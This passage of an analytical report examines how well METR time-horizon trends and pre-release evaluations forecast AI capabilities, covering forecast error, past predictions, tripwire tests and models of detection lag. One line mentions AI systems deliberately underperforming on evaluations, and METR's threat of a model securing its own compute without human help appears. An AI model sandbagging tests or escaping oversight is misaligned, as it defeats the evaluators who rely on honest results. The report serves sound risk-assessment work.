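| 12 months | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 24 months | 4.6 | 27 |

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, starting from each year in the records and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as *τ* + *τ*²/*m* predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced. Good and bad years tended to come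 in runs, so a forecast interval that assumes independent shocks should be widened by about 40%.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The standard deviation of the yearly changes was typically about three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. At that ratio, a capability that doubles three times a year would have yearly shocks of more than two doublings, while the example above assumed only one. The comparison is loose because time horizons aren't costs and have grown faster than anything in the dataset.

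Even a long and fairly steady trend may not continue. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes. They still estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### What an error in the slope does

People have disagreed about how fast time horizons double. If one forecaster uses a doubling time of four months and another uses seven, the ratio of their forecasts after *τ* months is

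$$2^{\,\tau/4-\tau/7}.$$

The forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6 after six months, 2.4 after 12 and 5.9 after 24. In the first few months the difference is small compared with the measurement error, so new results can't quickly show which forecast is right.

The slower figure is the original estimate by Kwa and colleagues, which covers the whole period from 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six models. METR's revised task collection later supported the faster pace.

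People planning a response usually want to know the date by which a capability will arrive. Going from 2.7 hours to 160 hours, about a working month, takes 5.9 doublings, which is about 24 months on the fast trend and 41 on the slow one. A difference of three months per doubling therefore moves the forecast date by almost a year and a half.

On a given trend, an error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the event is. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, the true level is 3.3 doublings lower, and the event comes 23 months later on the slow trend or 13 months later on the fast one. An error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling, so the more distant the event, the more of the uncertainty about its date comes from the doubling time rather than the starting level.

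The current level of capability can be very uncertain. A comment quoted in *how to game the metr plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 3.5 doublings above the bottom, which is 14 months of progress at the faster pace of one doubling every four months.

### The choice of curve

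These formulas assume that log capability grows linearly. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a straight line to METR's data and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A quadratic curve, in which growth speeds up, fitted about equally well, as did a power law, which can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve, which levels off. These models gave different forecasts, and the differences were larger for more distant targets.

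| Curve | One-month horizon, average forecast (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, average forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so a forecaster who reports only one leaves out much of the uncertainty. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on some future date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when that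 would happen.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models and still found that the curves fit almost equally well. Adding them also introduced a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well.

### Trend breaks

A kink is evidence of a trend break, and a prediction interval allows for breaks only if the forecaster builds them in. The technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied had several breaks, so their measured errors include the effects of those breaks. They could measure this because they had 53 histories, while a forecaster of AI capability has only one.

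The pace of AI progress may have changed again recently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, progress that took a year at the old pace would take between four and nine months.

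The same scores could also reflect a single jump followed by a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different selections of models and different lines. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. Over the next year, a doubled slope would bring 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while a slope 1.63 times the old one would bring less than 20.

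Discarding data from before a break removes the bias they would cause but makes the new slope less certain. Suppose a forecaster uses quarterly data to predict a year ahead. With two years of history, the variance of the forecast error is 4 + 16/8 = 6 times *K*². With only the six months since a break, it is 4 + 16/2 = 12 times *K*². For ordinary technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes. Using a long history is harder when the rate of progress has changed within the past year.

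### Errors in the metric and in the choice of models

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their two flexible models of task difficulty to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Both models predicted success on unseen tasks better than a standard version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The estimated horizons changed most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the fitted success curves were nearly the same as METR's, so a forecast that starts from today's level wouldn't change much.

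The re-analysis didn't challenge the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's underlying ability without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's trend therefore looks like a good record of ability, even where the hours attached to it are doubtful. But a target event stated in hours depends on the conversion from ability to hours. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length after that. If it rises slowly, a small gain in ability could make the measured horizon jump past a 160-hour threshold, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving.

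Repeating the tests reduces the noise less than one might expect. If a system's attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Running a task six more times mostly gives the same result, so narrowing the interval requires new tasks.

In ErnestScribbler's robustness check of November 2026, allowing for errors in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, but the doubling time stayed within 10% of its original value. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings a forecast date forward by about six to ten weeks at a four-month doubling time. A 10% change in the doubling time would move the date of the 160-hour mark by a little over ten weeks.

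METR's own checks are less reassuring about the slope, because many of them change the estimated horizons of the newest models most. For example, METR reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven, but changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. In the random-walk model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. If horizons seemed to double six times in two years, a cut of that size to the last point would lengthen the doubling time from four months to 4.6.

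The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted success curve. In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve, and removing them made it steeper.

A larger problem is that forecasters may be extrapolating the wrong quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons for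 real work are also growing more slowly. An accurate forecast of benchmark horizons could therefore give the wrong date for an event that depends on messy work inside a company.

Lewis's objection that AI capability has no good scale is more serious for extrapolation than for a simple alarm. An alarm that goes off when a model passes a threshold only requires benchmarks to rank models correctly. Extrapolation also requires the distances between models, and the choice of scale can affect whether progress seems to be speeding up.

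Forecasters usually fit the trend only to models that set a record, because they want to know about the frontier. This introduces a bias when measurements are noisy, since a model with a lucky result is more likely to look like a record. If three developers have equally good models, and each measurement has an independent error of 0.9 doublings (roughly what the interval for Opus 4.5 implies), the highest of the three results will be about three-quarters of a doubling too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the models take the same tests and share some of the error. But measurements have become noisier as models approach the limit of METR's tasks, so the bias is likely to be largest for the newest models, which makes the trend look steeper.

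### How benchmark forecasts did in backtests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested forecasting methods, checking how well each would have predicted past results, on 38 language models and six benchmarks. It sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

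The comparison covered six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, which was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, or a single score that captures most of the variation across other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses).

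| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods. Pimpale and colleagues suggest the date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. The comparison is noisy, though, because few of the 38 models were at the frontier.

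Because scores can't go above 100%, an error of eight points is large near the top of a benchmark, where it is the difference between failing one task in ten and failing one in 50. The errors are also averages over all three tests, so they don't show how quickly accuracy declines with forecast distance, for which Farmer and Lafond remain the better guide.

To forecast harder benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues had to assume how much effort developers would put into the software around a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their simple software and 62% with the best public version. They forecast scores of 54% with simple software and 87% with the best for January 2026, a gap of 33 points, which is more than three times the error in the backtest. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because their method left out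 the gains from letting models reason for longer.

Extrapolating from a cause of progress instead of the date doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers get better with practice. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between a date trend and a compute trend for AI therefore shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

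### How far ahead a trend can be read

A forecast is useful as an alarm only if it can separate "the event will have happened by then" from "it won't have". Let *D* be the number of doublings from the present horizon to the threshold, *T* the doubling time and *w*(*τ*) the half-width of the prediction interval, in doublings, at distance *τ*. The interval includes both answers whenever

$$\left|D-\frac{\tau}{T}\right|\le w(\tau).$$

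The table applies this to the random-walk example, with a doubling time of four months.

| Doublings to the threshold | Interval excludes the event until | Central forecast | Interval includes "not yet" until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 8 months | 31 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 24 months | 68 months |

In this example, the trend can rule the event out for at most about half the time until the central forecast date. After that, it can't settle the question for years. If the intervals are 40% wider, the 5 months in the middle row shrink to about 4, and the 12 months in the bottom row shrink to about 10. A trend break could shorten these periods further.

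The practical rule is to compare the first of these dates with the time a response needs. If a developer needs five months to build safeguards against a model with a 16-hour horizon, it should start when the best models reach two hours, even though the 16-hour model is still a year away on the central forecast. It will often finish months early, but if it waits until that model is five months away on the central forecast, it will be late about half the time.

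## How time-horizon forecasts have fared

By late 2026, several time-horizon forecasts were old enough to compare with measurements, though the most carefully documented one was not meant as a best guess.

### METR's worst case for April 2026

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also needed an upper limit on how far the horizon might grow, to judge whether OpenAI could, within six months, build a model able to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or one able to pay for and defend its own computers without human help.

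METR estimated uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data in layers. A computer randomly draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, so some tasks appear more than once in the new collection and others not at all. From each new collection, METR calculated a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years. Using the same collection for both matters because a draw with many hard tasks lowers every model's horizon at once.

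METR then extended each draw's trend, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house by then. If horizons double every four months, starting 60 days earlier raises every later forecast by about 40%. METR's upper limit for each date was the value that 97.5% of the draws stayed below, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give an upper limit below 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short to pose either danger.

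The bootstrap covers uncertainty about the tasks and the past growth rate but, as METR acknowledged, not the possibility that the trend will change. METR also pointed out that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

In March 2026, a month before the forecast date, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, above the worst case of 13 hours. This is an imperfect test of the forecast because METR had used OpenAI's growth rate to forecast OpenAI's models, and Anthropic built Mythos Preview. If four developers each had an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding their own worst case, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10%. METR had also switched to a larger task collection in January. According to METR, the switch left the long-run doubling time at 196 days, but it changed many individual horizons.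 The 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so its true horizon may have been well under 13 hours.

Even if the 16-hour figure is taken at face value, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was not far off. The difference is a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the four-month pace. The central trend was much further off. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a four-month doubling time reaches 16 hours in late September 2026, and a seven-month doubling time reaches it in May 2027.

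### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Mythos Preview was wide mainly because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Only five of the 228 tasks in the newer collection are expected to take a person 16 hours or more.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's time horizon precisely. Three times in eight, a model with an even chance on each task would solve at most one or at least four. If the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length, solving one would put the horizon at a quarter of its true length, and solving four would put it at four times its true length. Results on the shorter tasks narrow this range somewhat, but when a model solves nearly all of them, they show little about how much further it could go.

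In its November 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the longest time horizon its tasks could measure by constructing a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real model's result on every task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR's worst case for April was therefore already close to that limit.

The limit mattered most after April 2026. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, and Anthropic restricted it to roughly 40 organisations. Governments and software companies had good reason to ask when the next such model would come, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original graph ended with Mythos in May.

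METR's next figures, from the longer tasks used by Kinniment and colleagues, came on 20 November. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would have doubled almost twice during the six months when the graph had no new figures.

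Longer tasks may solve the problem only temporarily. Cotra argues that a one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long software project usually divides well. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks that can be done separately, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. But to the extent that it works, the number of hours stops measuring difficulty, and a forecast of 200 or 2,000 hours is no longer very informative about what a model can do.

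### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6's results had made those figures look much too low. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was noisy, but the raw results also suggested that the forecast was too low. Of 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

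November's results suggest that the correction went too far. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours in late November 2025. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach about 60 hours by the end of December 2026. That is well short of 100 hours, though it is outside Cotra's January range and about five months ahead of the median. The 80th percentile of the January forecast was about 40 hours, or a working week. The new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind, so neither forecast can be scored exactly.

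A larger group, with more evidence, made a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI specialists, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at prediction). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3.0 from the public.

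On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December, and at a four-month doubling time it was about two weeks of progress short of the experts' median. METR had run its tests in March, so the model had reached this horizon before anyone on the panel answered.

The experts' year-end median implies that they expected a doubling about every seven months, the trend METR had published a year earlier. Their longer-range forecast was even more cautious, with a median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Going from the experts' year-end median of 3.4 hours to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, so their two medians imply that progress would slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. If GPT-6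 Astra's horizon of a working week is measured at 50% success, its 80% horizon is probably around eight to ten hours, and it may have reached the eight-hour mark in the same year as the survey.

### Dates that moved in both directions

Forecasters have also expected too much. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, under which the time horizon might have reached eight hours by then. The best model, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings less. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, if its 12-hour estimate is roughly right.

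The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had a leading company deploying superhuman coders in March 2027, meaning AIs that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the original estimates and expected a later date, tracked how the forecasts changed. By January 2026, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had moved to late 2029, partly because progress had been slightly slower than expected, and Eli Lifland's had moved to early 2032.

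In April 2026 both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They had assumed that horizons doubled every five and a half months, but METR's data now suggested four months. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the skill the milestone required. FutureSearch's forecast moved only from 2032 to 2031, because it still expected bottlenecks in research and government.

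Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the next, larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than a superhuman coder. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

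The evidence for this last shift is uncertain. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion.

In under two years, this group's dates moved by more than two years one way and then back again. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but someone planning a three-year programme around these dates would have had to revise the plan several times. The forecasts also followed the time-horizon data, moving later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it sped up, so they gave little notice beyond the data itself. By November, the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues listed were no longer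 based on time horizons but on trends in research judgment, in how much faster staff said AI made them, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated.

### What a time horizon is specific to

All these forecasts concern how well AI does on tasks like METR's. Naam attributes the gap between time horizons on such tasks and those for work inside AI companies partly to how people build benchmarks. Benchmark builders need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which selects for clear-cut work.

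Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the longest 80% time horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so Naam's figure is 133 and 177 times as long. These ratios compare the frontier with the models that the companies happened to study. Like-for-like comparisons give ratios of 33 and 41.

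According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. The size of this gap is less certain, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and converting one scale into another at this level relies on a relationship observed in weaker models.

Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. This could greatly affect the 80% horizon. Suppose, as before, that the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the task length. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, regardless of length, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% horizon. If 19% are impossible, it has to succeed on almost 99% of the others, and its 80% horizon shrinks twentyfold, while its 50% horizon shrinks by less than half. Comparing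 the gap at the two success rates would therefore show how much of it is due to impossible tasks.

METR has never presented its time horizons as a measure of ordinary work, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. For this reason, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world skill in its November 2025 evaluation, citing agents that could solve hour-long programming problems yet made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. A study it ran in early 2025, when the best horizons were about an hour, found little or no gain in productivity when experienced open-source developers used AI, even on short tasks.

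Naam's critique is therefore strongest against people who read a 26-hour horizon as 26 hours of any work. The claim that horizons for real work are also growing more slowly would be more damaging if true, because METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. If growth is slower for work inside companies, dividing every horizon by 33 won't correct the forecasts. But Naam's evidence on growth inside OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to establish a separate trend.

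METR's November update tested some of the missing skills directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings don't provide a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

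How much this matters depends on the event being forecast. A machine can check whether an attacker has broken into a computer. Anthropic's security testers, quoted by FutureSearch, attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which are close to what METR's tasks measure. A rising time horizon was therefore a reasonable warning of better hacking, though it could not have shown that the next model would find flaws in every major browser.

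Time horizons are a much looser guide to the automation of AI research. Choosing what to study requires a kind of judgment that models did badly on. Yet METR also estimates that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. Both findings could be correct if researchers break their work into short pieces and check the results, since a model that can't be trusted with a day's work may still save a lot of time. Anthropic's models may also be better at real work than OpenAI's. Naam had little data from Anthropic to check this, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI does.

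### The notice it gave of Mythos Preview

The clearest test of the time horizon as an alarm, rather than as a forecast, is how long before Mythos Preview it would have gone off. The table gives three possible thresholds and the date on which METR listed a model above each one. These are publication dates, so the only delay still to be subtracted from the lead time is the time people need to decide.

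| Alarm threshold | Model and listing date | Time until METR tested Mythos Preview | Time until its restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | GPT-5, 6 August 2025 | 7–8 months | 8–9 months |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, 19 December 2025 | 2–3 months | About 4 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February 2026 | 1–6 weeks | 6–10 weeks |

The original seven-month doubling time implied 21 months of notice from the lowest threshold, and the four-month doubling time implied 12. The actual notice was seven to eight months.

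That was still enough warning for some responses. A developer that needed five months to build safeguards and started when METR listed GPT-5 would have finished in January 2026, about two months before METR tested Mythos Preview. If the developer had instead waited until the central forecast put a 16-hour model five months away, it would have finished about three months after the test. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time put such a model in late June, so the developer would have started in late January.

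This is one episode, and nobody knows how often a two-hour alarm would have been followed by a slower year. Anyone who reset the alarm after Mythos Preview, to 32 hours for example, would have got no warning from METR's graph. The graph showed no model between May and November, and by November models that could do a week's work were already public.

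## Evaluations before release: specific warnings at short notice

Once a model exists, people can test it directly instead of extending a trend. A test gives advance warning if its pass mark is below the capability people fear, because a model that passes may still be harmless while its successors may not be. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), threat modelling first identifies the level of capability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. Testers then design evaluations to show when a system is approaching that level.

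A lower pass mark gives an earlier alarm but weaker evidence of danger. A model can therefore pass one test and fail another that measures similar skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025) compares the model with human experts on several biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 22.1% (median expert) | Above the experts, like every model compared |
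| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 40%, counting refusals as successes |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | 77%, or above 80% counting refusals as successes |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below the experts, like every model compared |

Models trained for safety refuse some dangerous questions, so testers who count refusals as failures may underestimate what a model knows. A developer that relied on the virology test for a warning would already have received one, but the published procedures would not yet have produced one. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to the model, as it had with GPT-5.

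### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a way to choose between easy and hard tests. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.) The proposal starts from an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, called a tripwire, the developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

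A good tripwire is part of a plausible route to catastrophe, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. It might arrive fairly soon, and protecting against it is too difficult for developers to adopt the protections straight away. Karnofsky's six candidates include advising a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. The other three concern state weapons programmes, state hacking and professional persuasion.

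For each tripwire, Karnofsky outlines a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. To test whether a model can help people make weapons, evaluators could have it coach novices through harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as making the weapon itself. To test hacking, experts like those in a mid-level state programme could use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

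Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it removes that reassurance. Models can go from failing to passing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later.

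Karnofsky suggests designing easy tests by working backwards from the limit evaluation. If a model can't pass the limit evaluation without a certain skill, testers can check for that skill with an easy test. The skill is a bottleneck, like the first-layer head in Howe's experiments, so an alarm based on it can still be false.

A limit evaluation should give fewer false alarms but much less notice. A model that passes may still be unable to cause harm outside a controlled test, but Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility that it can, because no harder test is practical. If the warning is meant to come before the capability exists, a pass gives almost no lead time, and developers can gain more notice only by keeping the model unreleased. The test may also take longer to run than the notice it gives. The novice biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which closely resembles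 Karnofsky's proposal, took more than a year.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

A well-placed threshold helps only if someone notices when an AI system crosses it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It puts all dangers on a single scale, where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the true level of the current AI system. Testers estimate *y<sub>t</sub>* as *ŷ*, the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests in the model never give false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

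The detection rate *r*(*y*) describes how thoroughly people test around level *y*. On a very short stretch of the scale, of length *du*, the chance of detecting something is *r*(*u*)*du*. The chance that testers detect nothing between a level *y* and the system's true level is therefore

$$P(\hat y \le y)=\exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If *y* is the danger threshold *y*\*, this is the chance that a system has crossed it and nobody knows. With a constant detection rate, the chance that testers have noticed is

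$$1-e^{-r\,(y_t-y^*)},$$

and their estimate ends up about 1/*r* below the truth on average.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. They compare a thorough testing programme with a weaker one. Detection rates of 2 for the thorough programme and 0.5 for the weaker one reproduce their results. They then suppose testers run short of resources, so the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. The lags are averages over the crossings that testers eventually detect.

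| | Thorough: never detected | Thorough: lag | Weaker: never detected | Weaker: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady testing | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Little testing above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The weaker programme seems to get faster when testers cut back, but only because the average leaves out the crossings they never detect. Testers miss 8% of crossings with steady testing and 41% without it.

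All of these lags begin when a model crosses the threshold. To get a warning before a model reaches the feared level, testers have to set the alarm threshold some distance *b* below that level. They will then notice in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*rb*</sup>. If *b* is one unit, the probability is 86% for the thorough programme and 39% for the weaker one. The weaker programme would need a *b* of four units to reach 86%, and its alarms would then be much weaker evidence of danger.

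Bova and colleagues also simulated how to spend a limited budget. Testers who concentrate on dangers just beyond current capabilities can fall further behind when capability rises faster than expected. Concentrating on a distant threshold instead leaves them unable to see systems approaching it, and people may take the lack of results as a sign of safety. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that the longer people wait to build good tests, the more they have to spend in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

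The model omits much of what makes testing difficult. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't work out detection rates for real evaluations and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Because the model leaves out false positives, it can't show how many more false alarms a lower threshold would cause. The paper also lists problems that a higher detection rate might not solve, such as AI systems that deliberately underperform and staff who dismiss a warning as a false positive because a deadline is close.

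A later simulation in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used real data to study the effect of tight budgets. Bova extended METR's original seven-month doubling trend to 2030 and tested a simulated model every three months. In METR's data, the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubled whenever the time a human needed for the task doubled. A full evaluation had to cover the range from tasks the model completed 90% of the time to tasks it completed 10% of the time.

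When money was short, testers in the simulation dropped the hardest tasks first. If difficulty *x* is measured in doublings of human time, and testers use *r* tasks per doubling, a budget *R* covers tasks from the easiest level *b* up to

$$u = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{R\ln 2}{r\,d}+2^{\,b/d}\right),$$

where *d* is the number of doublings of human time that doubles the cost, here about 1. Suppose again that the odds of success equal the model's time horizon divided by the task length. The full range then runs from a ninth of the horizon to nine times the horizon. A tenth of the full budget pays only for tasks up to the horizon itself, so testers lose every task that the model would fail more often than not.

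Bova compared two ways of scoring the results, with an alarm threshold of about 290 hours of human work. METR's method, which fits a curve to successes and failures, detected the crossing on time even with a much smaller budget. The other method, meant to represent ordinary practice, was a weighted total that gave more credit for harder tasks. It worked well only with close to the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, not at all before 2030.

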